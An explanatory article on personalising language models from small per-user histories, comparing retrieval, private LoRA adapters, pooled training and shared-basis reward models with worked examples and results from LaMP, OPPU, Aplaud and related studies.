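# Personalising language models from little data: per-user fine-tuning, pooled group data and privacy

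## Adapting a language model to one person

Personalising a language model means changing its outputs to suit one user. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers inside the network, of which large models have billions. Developers set these weights by training the model on a very large collection of text and then on smaller sets of chosen examples. This usually produces a single model for everybody, although one user may want short, dry answers and another long, friendly ones.

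Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that output, shifts the weights in the direction that raises it, and repeats this over many examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The new model is as large as the original, as Hu, Shen and colleagues pointed out in *LoRA* (2021), so a developer who fine-tuned a model for each of a thousand users would have to store a thousand complete models.

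Information about a person can enter the system through the prompt, the weights, or a reward model, a separate model that scores how much a user, or people in general, would like a response. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same division, into the input, model and objective levels.

### The prompt

The simplest method is to put information about the user in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. A sentence or two about the user's profession and taste may be enough for some purposes. A long user history (the texts, choices or ratings available for personalising the model to one user) is harder to include, because models accept limited input and every extra token adds computation to each request.

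Retrieval avoids this by selecting from the history. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which one function turns the user's request into a search query, a retriever returns the few of that user's past texts that match best, and a second function joins these texts and the request into one prompt. If a journalist wants a headline, the retriever looks for the journalist's earlier articles on similar subjects, and the prompt includes their headlines. Some retrievers count shared words, some compare vectors that represent meaning, and some take the newest items.

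It matters a good deal which item from a person's history is put in the prompt. In one test, a model must predict which of two papers a researcher will cite, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small model fine-tuned for the task was right 51.8% of the time without retrieval, 59.8% with a random paper by the same researcher in the prompt, and 68.8% with the researcher's paper closest in meaning to the request.

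Retrieval does not change the model's weights for each user, so it works even when the developer cannot modify them. But it depends on the user's history containing something relevant to the request. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that prompts can steer surface behaviour but do not easily change how a model reasons. It recommends prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences.

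### The weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, makes it affordable to give each user some weights of their own. Much of a language model consists of large matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would learn a correction of the same size. LoRA freezes W₀ and restricts the correction to the product of two thin matrices:

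W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 8. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, which leaves the model as fast as before, or keep them separate and swap in different corrections. A small set of trained weights attached to a frozen model is called an adapter.

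B holds d × r numbers and A holds r × k, so each correction has r(d + k) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8. Its correction has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. A model with 32 layers and two corrected matrices in each layer has 64 such corrections, or 4.19 million trainable numbers. That is a tiny fraction of the billions in the frozen model, but still a large number to estimate from one person's writing.

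Storage was the first obstacle to giving each user their own model, and LoRA largely removes it. Salemi and Zamani (2025) calculate in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that a full copy of the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5-XXL takes 45 GB, while a rank-8 adapter takes about 55 MB. For a million users, the totals are 45,000 TB and 55 TB, and all the users can share one running copy of the frozen model. The smaller size does not have to reduce quality. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA, configured correctly, can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

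To train an adapter for one person, a developer must turn that user's history into training examples. Salemi and Zamani used different methods for different kinds of text. For an email, they used the body as the input and the subject line as the output. A tweet has no separate input, so they split it at a random point and trained the model to produce the second part from the first. An adapter trained on one user's data and used only for that user is a private adapter.

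### The reward model

Past texts show how a person writes, which may differ from what that person likes to read. Evidence of what a person likes usually comes as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of several models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. Such judgements are easy to collect because comparing two answers takes much less effort than writing an ideal one.

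The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to scores. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a short answer has reward 2 for some user and a long answer has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the user should pick the short answer in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, so preference pairs can be used to infer differences in reward but not its absolute level. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. To build one, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on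 many pairs.

Developers can then use the reward model to fine-tune the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Alternatively, they can leave the language model's weights unchanged and use the reward model's scores to guide its choice of tokens as it writes.

The ordinary reward model does not take the user as an input. If a second person has the opposite taste, with a reward of 1 for the short answer and 2 for the long one, that person picks the short answer only 27 times in 100. In a training set with equal numbers of choices from both people, the short answer wins half the time, so a single reward model gives the two answers equal scores, which match neither person's taste. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore write the personalised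 reward as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The formula stays the same, but the scores must now come from that one user's comparisons, which Xie and colleagues note are frequently too few for meaningful learning.

### How much data one user supplies

Salemi and colleagues built the LaMP (Language Model Personalization) benchmark to compare methods on real users' histories. Each test case consists of an input, the output the user produced, and a history of the same user's earlier items. Researchers still use the benchmark; *Less Is Personal* (2026) tests on six of its seven tasks.

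| Task | What the model must produce | Source of the histories | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers the author will cite | Scientific papers | 84 papers |
| Movie tagging | One of 15 tags for a film | MovieLens | 87 tagged films |
| Product rating | The stars that go with a review | Amazon reviews | 185 reviews |
| News headlines | A headline for an article | Huffington Post | 205 articles |
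| Scholarly titles | A title for an abstract | Scientific papers | 88 papers |
| Email subjects | A subject line for an email | Avocado, a private email collection | 56 emails |
| Tweet paraphrasing | A tweet reworded in the user's style | Sentiment140 | 16 tweets |

These averages come from the version of LaMP that splits each user's items by date, using older items as the history and newer ones as tests. A second version splits the data by user, to test methods on people who weren't in the training data.

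Averages overstate how much history the typical user has. For films, the standard deviation is 190 around a mean of 87, so a few people must tag far more than the mean and most far less. LaMP also includes only fairly active users, since it excludes researchers with fewer than 50 papers, reviewers with fewer than 100 reviews and Twitter users with fewer than 10 tweets of reasonable length. It therefore contains only milder cases of cold start, the situation of a user with little or no history. Even the "new" users in the version divided by user have a history, which for tweets averages 18 items.

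Sixteen tweets come to roughly 300 tokens. The rank-8 adapter described above has 4.19 million numbers to set.

### One adapter per user

Salemi and colleagues considered fine-tuning a model for every user but chose retrieval because fine-tuning would need too much computing and storage. One PEFT Per User (OPPU) took up per-user fine-tuning with adapters. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave two reasons for this design. The first is that retrieval can fail when nothing in a person's history resembles the current request, whereas an adapter learns patterns from the whole history. The second is ownership, because an adapter is small enough for its user to keep, whereas prompt-based methods often require people to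 send their history to a company's central model. The ownership argument holds only if the user also controls the training, and it is weaker if the user adds retrieval, as OPPU allows, because past texts then go to the central model in the prompt.

OPPU works in two stages. Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model, Llama-2-7B, on the task with other users' data and merged the result into its weights. They then froze this model and trained one private LoRA adapter for each test user on that user's history alone.

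The paper's test users were the 100 people with the longest histories in each task, and their average history ranged from about 56 items to about 960, depending on the task. In the tweet task, these people had 121 tweets each, nearly eight times the LaMP average. The paper's main result, that private adapters beat the prompt-based methods on all seven tasks, therefore comes from people with unusually long histories.

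OPPU is also less individual than its name suggests, because its first stage teaches the base model the task from other people's data. The private adapters also had much in common. When Tan and colleagues compared different users' adapters, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was generally between 0.4 and 0.7. Some of that similarity must come from the shared task, as they suspected for scholarly titles, but a more recent experiment also suggests that personal adapters have much in common. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 150 people on web pages from their search histories. They found that an adapter's average gain on other people's text was about 70% of its average gain on unseen text from its own person.

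If much of what an adapter learns from one person also holds for others, relearning it for every user from a few dozen items is wasteful. A developer could instead learn the common part from other users' data and use the individual's few items for the rest. But the contributors' data would then shape a component that strangers use. Salemi and Zamani rejected this on privacy grounds, and in their experiments no user's data could influence another user's model. A developer who wants to personalise for ordinary users has to choose between training on each user's short history alone and learning from many people at once.

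## Why a private LoRA does poorly when the user has little data

A private adapter trained on a short history tends to overfit, reproducing the examples in that history without improving on new ones. A person's texts mix lasting habits with incidental details, such as a news story they happened to tweet about one week. Training can separate the two in a long history, because the habits recur and the incidental details mostly do not, but sixteen tweets provide very little basis for doing so.

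### How training on a few examples goes wrong

The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 4.19 million weights, about 14,000 for every token in sixteen tweets. A vast number of different settings of those weights would fit the sixteen tweets equally well but give different predictions for a seventeenth. The resulting setting therefore depends on the training procedure, which changes whichever weights reduce the error on the sixteen tweets fastest.

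When a user has little data, the adapter can learn features that match the user's choices only by chance. Suppose a user has judged ten preference pairs, and a developer lists 1,000 features of the responses, such as being longer or opening with a greeting. Assume that each feature is present in exactly one response of every pair, and that none is related to the user's taste. The probability that a given feature matches all ten choices, or the opposite of all ten, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 512. About two of the 1,000 features will therefore seem to predict the user's taste perfectly. With three pairs the number rises to about 250, and with thirty it is practically zero. These figures are rough because real features overlap, but a language model also represents far more than 1,000 features.

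People also choose inconsistently. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the user's reward for the short answer is higher by 1, so the user picks it in about 73 of 100 comparisons. With only five comparisons, the long answer has about a one in eight chance of winning most of them. If it does, training pushes the adapter away from what the user likes. With 25 comparisons, that chance is below one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that the user's taste is fixed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real interests shift and conflict over time, and OPPU trains a single adapter on the user's whole history.

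The number of epochs, or passes through all the training examples, also matters. In early epochs, the model mostly learns what many examples share, because learning that a person writes short tweets in lower case, for example, reduces the error on all of them at once. The remaining error is increasingly specific to single examples, and the model can reduce it in later epochs only by memorising those examples.

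An adapter also affects every request, including those unrelated to the user's history, so training it can damage skills the model already had. Wigbels and colleagues saw this happen with adapters trained on web pages from people's search histories. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions by naming a letter, the adapted models did no better than chance. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the wording of the four options, the adapted models got 70–72% of a set of control questions right, against 50% for the original model. The adapted models still had the knowledge they needed but had lost the ability to follow the format. Wigbels and colleagues expected this because they trained on running text with no general examples mixed in, and they attribute such losses to this kind of training rather than to the model's small size (0.6 billion parameters).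 Training on pairs of requests and answers may do less damage, although fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour.

Their study also shows that fitting a person's text does not guarantee a better match with the person. Each adapter fitted its own participant's pages better than other people's. But on 36 general knowledge questions, the model's top answers matched the participants' answers no more often with the adapter (32.9%) than without it (33.7%). Where participants had answered wrongly, the probability the model gave to their chosen option fell from 27.4% to 23.0%, so the adapters made the model more knowledgeable but less like the individual. These histories contained far more text than sixteen tweets, so having more text does not help much if it is only indirect evidence of what a developer wants to predict.

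### Private LoRA against retrieval

Salemi and Zamani ran the largest direct comparison of private adapters with retrieval. They used FlanT5-XXL on all seven LaMP tasks and trained adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64 for 50 epochs on each user's history. This produced 37,560 adapters and took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. For retrieval, they put four items from the user's history in the prompt and tried several retrievers. The best was RSPG, a model that picks a retriever for each request.

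On average across the tasks, private LoRA improved on the unpersonalised model by 1.07%, retrieval by 14.92%, and the two together by 15.98%. The table gives one measure per task. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with the text the user wrote.

| Task and measure | No personalisation | Private LoRA, best rank | Retrieval (RSPG) | Both, best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
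| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

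Even 1.07% is generous, since it matches the result of picking the best of the four ranks separately for each measure, though the choice of rank made little difference. Email subjects showed one of the larger gains. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails come from a private collection that FlanT5 had not seen, whereas its original training probably included much of the public text used in the other tasks.

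To test whether short histories were to blame, they scored each user +1 if the adapter helped and −1 if it hurt, left out users for whom nothing changed, and compared the scores with history length. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories. Scholarly titles were an exception. There, the researchers with the longest lists of papers tend to be senior and may not have written the text themselves. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter did harm, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in the history. Retrieval helped less as histories grew, probably because the right item became harder to find.

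The analysis supports lack of data as an explanation, but it compares different people, and those with long histories may differ in other ways. The adapters also struggled because nobody had tuned FlanT5 for these tasks, so each adapter had to learn both the task and the person from a single history. In citation identification, the adapter could not practise the task because the history contains only the researcher's own papers. Salemi and Zamani instead trained it to write an abstract from a title, then tested it on choosing between two references. Given that mismatch, it is unsurprising that accuracy was 50.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

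### Taking data away from the same people

A cleaner test keeps the users fixed and shortens their histories. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that predicts a person's answer to a survey question from their answers to other questions. Li and colleagues used two Pew Research Center surveys, one on gender and leadership and one on trust in science, and took the 200 people who had answered the most questions in each. The surveys supplied 6,104 and 7,582 questions in total, or about 31 and 38 per person. Mostly these were used for training, with 80% giving the model roughly 24 and 30 answers from each person. Li and colleagues then cut this training data in steps down to 10%, leaving two or three answers per person.

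| Share of training data kept | Gender and leadership: answers per person | Accuracy | Trust in science: answers per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 68.4% | 30 | 79.4% |
| 60% | 15 | 67.8% | 18 | 73.6% |
| 40% | 10 | 66.8% | 12 | 73.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 65.1% | 6 | 72.2% |
| 10% | 2–3 | 63.3% | 3 | 69.1% |
| Non-personalised LoRA | – | 65.2% | – | 72.1% |

The last row is a single LoRA trained on everybody's answers. Personalisation doesn't improve it with five or six answers per person, and makes it worse with two or three. On the gender survey, it gets about 12 fewer of the roughly 610 test questions right, which could be partly luck, but accuracy falls on both surveys as the data shrinks.

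The loss also appears earlier in macro-F1 than in accuracy. Macro-F1 gives every answer option equal weight, however few people choose it. On the science survey, it dropped from 0.725 with the full data to 0.500 with 60% of it, while accuracy was still above the non-personalised level. Predictions seem to suffer first on the less common answers, where a personal model would be most useful. Even with 10% of the data, however, macro-F1 remained above the non-personalised LoRA's 0.453.

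The non-personalised LoRA is hard to beat because every prompt contained a short profile of the respondent, made from demographic data and ten survey answers. Li and colleagues removed the profile in a separate experiment with Llama-2-7B. On the gender survey, the non-personalised LoRA's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 45.8%, while an OPPU adapter's fell only from 66.5% to 62.7%. A few lines in the prompt could evidently supply much of what the adapter had learned about a person.

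The personal part of the Aplaud model is much smaller than a plain private LoRA. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns at rank 64. A private LoRA would train both thin matrices for each user, which comes to 524,288 numbers. Li and colleagues instead train one correction BA on everyone's data and rewrite it, by a standard method called singular value decomposition, as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are 64 directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are 64 directions in its output, and Σ holds the strength of the link between each pair. All users share these. The weights for user u are then

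W_u = W₀ + s·U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u β_uᵀ

where s is a scaling factor. The personal matrix C_u has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which strengthen, weaken or mix the shared directions. The vectors α_u and β_u, of 4,096 numbers each, add one direction that belongs to this user alone. This makes 12,288 personal numbers, about one forty-third of the private LoRA's total. A second version, Aplaud+, compresses C_u further.

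So two or three answers were too few even for a small personal correction to a model that had already learned the survey from other people. Li and colleagues did not test a plain private LoRA with the same reduced numbers of answers, so it may break even at more or fewer than five or six.

The evidence of overfitting from longer training is weaker. Doubling training from 5 to 10 epochs lowered the accuracy of Aplaud+ on three of five surveys, by up to 2.4 points, and raised it slightly on the other two. Giving each user eight directions of their own instead of one lowered accuracy on four of the five surveys and left it unchanged on the fifth. Most of these changes were small, but neither longer training nor more personal parameters reliably improved accuracy.

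### Why OPPU's adapters did better

Tan and colleagues reported much larger gains than Salemi and Zamani, using adapters of the same rank (8) on mostly the same tasks. The table shows the effect of OPPU's private adapters without retrieval and the amount of data used in each stage of training.

| Task and measure | Training examples from other users | Average items in the user's own history | Before the private adapter | After |
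|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification, accuracy | 7,919 | 318 | 0.659 | 0.683 |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 3,181 | 56 | 0.478 | 0.600 |
| News categories, accuracy | 3,662 | 220 | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 22,388 | 960 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 7,275 | 270 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 16,075 | 443 | 0.476 | 0.519 |
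| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 14,826 | 121 | 0.527 | 0.539 |

Movie tagging improved by 12 percentage points and the rating error fell by a fifth. But retrieval alone did better than an adapter alone on news categories, headlines and tweets, and most of OPPU's best scores came from combining an adapter with retrieved items or a written profile.

Part of the disagreement with Salemi and Zamani comes from the choice of users. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose people with long histories because they thought anyone who wants to own a personal model should expect to contribute a lot of data. *MTA* (2025) used the same benchmark but tested 100 people with notably limited histories. Tan and colleagues also tested less active users on movie tagging and tweets, with 20 people at each level of activity. OPPU outperformed the other methods at every level, and an adapter combined with retrieval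 had a larger lead when histories were longer.

History length cannot explain the movie result, though. OPPU's users had tagged 56 films on average, fewer than the 87 in Salemi and Zamani's data. Yet OPPU's adapter added 12 points, while Salemi and Zamani's added 0.1.

The starting model is a likelier explanation. Before private training began, Llama-2-7B had seen 3,181 tagging examples from other people and had learned what the fifteen tags mean and how to reply with one of them. It then only had to learn from a user's own 56 films how that user's tagging differs from everyone else's. One person in the paper, for example, often chose "based on a book". The private training examples also resembled the test, since each paired a film's description with the user's tag. When Tan and colleagues kept only the descriptions in the history, accuracy without retrieval dropped from 60.0% to 48.6%, and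 with only the tags it was 49.9%. Both are close to the 47.8% of the model with no private adapter.

Tan and colleagues also trained for two or three epochs instead of 50, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-fiftieth as large, and on a different base model, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of the pooled stage. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) measured the stages one at a time in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, which uses OPPU as a baseline for their own method. In movie tagging, Llama-2-7B was right 3.2% of the time with no tuning, 47.0% after tuning on other users' data, and 61.9% with a private adapter on top. Three quarters of the improvement came from the pooled stage. In news categorisation the figures were 35.5%, 78.3% and 80.1%, so the private adapter added less than two points.

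Some of the pooled stage's contribution has little to do with personal taste. Random guessing among fifteen tags would be right about 6.7% of the time, so a model that scores 3.2% is probably failing to give a valid tag. A developer could teach it the format with examples from paid annotators instead of users. But OPPU used examples from users, and the adapters of all 100 test users build on weights trained on that data.

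The word "private" therefore describes only the last step of training in OPPU and in other private adapters built this way. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), per-user training can run on a phone because it needs only data that the phone already holds, whereas the earlier task stage "needs data that no single device holds" and runs on a server. A user of such a system can keep their own history on the device but still depends on other people's histories. Salemi and Zamani's adapters, which gained 1.07%, had no pooled stage.

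### Remedies that use only the user's own data

A developer who wants to avoid pooling can limit how long the LoRA trains. Early stopping means setting aside part of the user's history, checking the error on it during training, and stopping when that error no longer falls. Wigbels and colleagues did this with a limit of ten epochs, and they had enough web pages per person to spare some. With sixteen tweets, setting aside three leaves only thirteen for training, and the error on three tweets is too noisy to show reliably when to stop. The developer could instead fix the number of epochs in advance, but they would normally choose that number based on what worked for other users, which is a mild form of pooling.

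Gentle training also protects against harm, but it adds no information. Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters on a single past item per person in the news category task. Accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 78.3% for the pooled model alone, and macro-F1 was the same for both. A gain this small hardly justifies storing an adapter for each person.

Retrieval works better with short histories because it does not have to estimate any weights. Salemi and Zamani recommend it for people with little data, but their figure of 14.92% depends on RSPG's choice of retriever. BM25, a standard retriever that matches words and needs no training, improved the same measures by about 8% on average, with large gains on citations and email subjects and slight losses on titles and tweets. Retrieval also needs relevant items in the history. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 items in each history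 that were least similar to the request. In citation identification, accuracy with retrieval fell to 62.6%, below the 65.9% of the model with no personal information, while the private adapter stayed at 68.3%. A new user with three past items will often have none that are relevant to the request, and will also lack the long history from which those adapters had learned.

Lowering the rank leaves fewer parameters to estimate, but it reduced accuracy in the one experiment that tested a wide range of ranks. Li and colleagues trained OPPU adapters on the science survey, with about 30 answers per person. Accuracy was 72.1% without personalisation, 73.1% at rank 1, 75.8% at rank 8 and 77.0% at rank 64, although the largest adapter had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. A likely reason is that one of LoRA's two thin matrices starts with random values and changes little during brief training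 on 30 answers. This matrix determines which directions in the layer's input the adapter can respond to. A rank-1 adapter has only one such direction for each weight matrix it adapts, so it will usually miss the useful ones. A higher rank gives an adapter more chances to include some of them.

Aplaud+ had slightly more personal parameters than the rank-1 adapter (0.038% of the model's size, compared with 0.033%) and reached 79.4% on the same survey. Like a rank-1 adapter, it gives each user one direction of their own per matrix, but it also adjusts for each user the directions that Li and colleagues had trained on the whole group's answers.

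## How other people's data reduces the error

Suppose a developer has five ratings from one person and five from each of a thousand others. The developer can use only the person's own ratings, use only everybody's average, or combine the two. Partial pooling combines them by estimating each user's parameters from both that user's data and the pattern across users. Methods differ in what they take from other people's data, but one simple calculation shows when that data helps and by how much.

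### Partial pooling for one trait

Let θ be the answer length a user truly prefers, measured on some numerical scale. Across the population, θ has mean m and variance t². The developer has n ratings from this user. Each rating equals θ plus random noise with variance s², because mood and subject also affect what people say they like.

The average of the user's own ratings, x̄, has an expected squared error of s²/n, which falls as the user supplies more. The population mean m has an expected squared error of t², however many ratings the user supplies. A weighted average of the two is

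estimate = w x̄ + (1 − w) m

and its error is w(x̄ − θ) + (1 − w)(m − θ). The first part comes from noise in the ratings and the second from the user's difference from other people. These are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up:

expected squared error = w² s²/n + (1 − w)² t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w = t² / (t² + s²/n). Putting this weight back into the formula gives

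expected squared error = 1 / (1/t² + n/s²)

which is always smaller than both s²/n and t². The table uses s² = 1 and t² = 0.1.

| Ratings from the user (n) | Error, user's ratings alone | Error, population mean alone | Error, combination | Weight on the user's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.91 |

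Rewriting the formula as s² / (n + s²/t²) shows that knowing the population reduces the error as much as s²/t² extra ratings would, here ten. Someone with five ratings gets an estimate as good as fifteen ratings would give, which cuts the error by two thirds. For someone with 100 ratings, the error falls by only 9%. Pooling therefore helps new users most and heavy users, who supply most of the data, least. It also helps less when people differ more. With t² = 1, knowing the population would reduce the error only as much as one extra rating.

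Each contributor needs to give only a few ratings. If 1,000 people give five ratings each, the average of all their ratings has an expected squared error of (t² + s²/5)/1,000 = 0.0003 as an estimate of m, which is small enough to ignore. The same ratings can be used to estimate the two variances. The variance within each person's ratings gives an estimate of s². The variance between people's averages is expected to be t² + s²/n, so subtracting s²/n from it gives an estimate of t².

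The calculation needs the user's taste to be stable and the noise in different ratings to be independent, though preferences need not follow a bell curve. Five ratings made in the same bad mood may share an error that averaging does not remove. The new user must also come from the same population as the contributors, and the developer's estimate of t² must be about right. If the developer believes that t² is 0.1 and it is really 0.5, the weight on five ratings stays at one third and the expected error is 0.24, which is worse than using the user's ratings alone. The errors in the table are also averages over users. Even with the right t², someone more than two standard deviations from the mean would get a better estimate from their own five ratings alone.

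### Reward models with a shared basis

A reward model must score any response to any prompt, so it needs more than one trait. A language model can summarise a prompt and response as a vector of d features, often several thousand, but giving each user a separate weight for every feature leads straight back to overfitting. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a model that has far fewer personal numbers (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward for user i is the inner product

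r_i(x, y) = ⟨ψ(x, y), θ_i⟩

The function ψ, the shared basis, turns a prompt x and response y into k scores, where k is much smaller than d. The vector θ_i holds user i's weight for each score. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

Suppose ψ scores each answer for brevity and warmth, giving a short answer (2, 0) and a long one (0, 1). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.6), the rewards are 1.6 and 0.6, so by the Bradley–Terry formula this user picks the short answer about 73% of the time. For a user with weights (0.2, 1.4), the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and this user picks it about 27% of the time. These are the two people whom a single reward model could not distinguish. In practice, training finds the scores that best explain the recorded choices, and these may not correspond to qualities with names, such as brevity or warmth.

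The developer first fits ψ and all the contributors' weights together on their preference pairs. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes ψ and fits only the new θ_i. This second fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with just k unknowns.

If ψ is a linear function from d features to k scores, the shared model for N users has dk + Nk numbers to fit, compared with Nd for separate models. With 4,096 features, six scores and 1,000 users, that is about 30,600 numbers instead of 4.1 million, and each new user adds six instead of 4,096. Other people's data provided a typical value in the one-trait example, but here it is used to find a small set of ways in which people differ. The individual's own answers are then used to estimate where that person stands on each.

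### How many comparisons a user must still supply

Park and colleagues measure how much reward a user loses because the developer tuned the language model with an estimated reward function instead of the true one. If ψ is linear and each user supplies n comparisons, their upper bound on this loss, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

√( k²(1 + d/N)/n + k/n )

The number of contributors N appears only in the term d/N. As more people contribute, this term shrinks towards zero, and the thousands of features eventually add almost nothing to the bound. The whole bound falls with the square root of n, the number of answers from the user, so halving it takes four times as many answers from that user. A new user who contributed nothing to ψ gets almost the same guarantee.

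Even unlimited data from other people cannot replace the user's own answers. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can bring the loss below a constant times √(k/n). Other people's data can reduce what a developer must learn about a user from thousands of things to k, but the developer must still learn those k things from that user.

These guarantees require every user's true reward to fit the shared basis, and the contributors' weights to be spread over all k directions. If none of the contributors' choices depend on humour, the model cannot learn a score for humour during training, and a later user who cares about jokes cannot fix this by answering more questions. Park and colleagues also analyse a coarser approach for users with too little data to fit individual weights. Each user joins whichever of several clusters best explains their choices, and everyone in a cluster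 shares a model. The error includes the mismatch between the user and the cluster, which more data does not remove.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the assumption that everyone fits the basis. They add a LoRA correction BA_i to the reward model's weights, training B on everyone's comparisons and A_i on user i's alone. In the earlier example of a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, sharing B among 1,000 users cuts the number of parameters per user from 65,536 to about 32,800, including each user's share of B. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with this count, so sharing B roughly halves the number needed. This is a modest reduction compared with Park and colleagues' model, in which each user has only k weights.

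Their bound also contains error terms that remain however much data each user supplies. One measures the variation among all users that the best k shared directions miss. Another, b_i, measures how far user i's true correction is from the closest one those directions allow. Because b_i can be close to zero for most users and large for a few, an average over users would hide the large errors.

Both analyses give better guarantees when users vary a lot along each of the k shared directions. Park and colleagues call this condition diversity, but Liu and colleagues interpret it as low diversity, because variation concentrated in k directions leaves less variation outside them.

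Liu and colleagues tested their method on TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method they tested. But they used data from only the five most active workers, with 5,373 comparisons each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method works with short histories.

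Groups with little data can gain for the same reason as individuals. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) first tested a method that trains a separate reward model for each group and then tunes the language model for whichever group is worst off. They used film reviews, with a majority who preferred positive reviews and a minority who preferred concise ones. The minority got poor results unless it made up about 20% of the population, because its reward model had too few examples. Learning a shared basis from both groups raised win rates by up to 20% in their experiments.

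### Is it enough to have fewer numbers?

A shared basis leaves fewer numbers to estimate and brings in other people's choices. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) leaves fewer numbers to estimate without using other people's choices. Each user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking one of several responses to each. GPT-4o receives the questionnaire without anyone's choices and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, so only the user's 20 weights have to be learned.

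Thonet and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated users. DnD has ten fantasy characters choosing among three actions, with 64 training questions per character. ELIP has eight users choosing among four explanations, with 50 training questions each. The table shows how often each type of reward model, built on Phi-4-Mini, picked the user's preferred response.

| Reward model | DnD, training questions | DnD, new questions | ELIP, training questions | ELIP, new questions |
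|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.0% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| LoRA | 73.4% | 60.2% | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| FaST, 20 weights | 75.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% |

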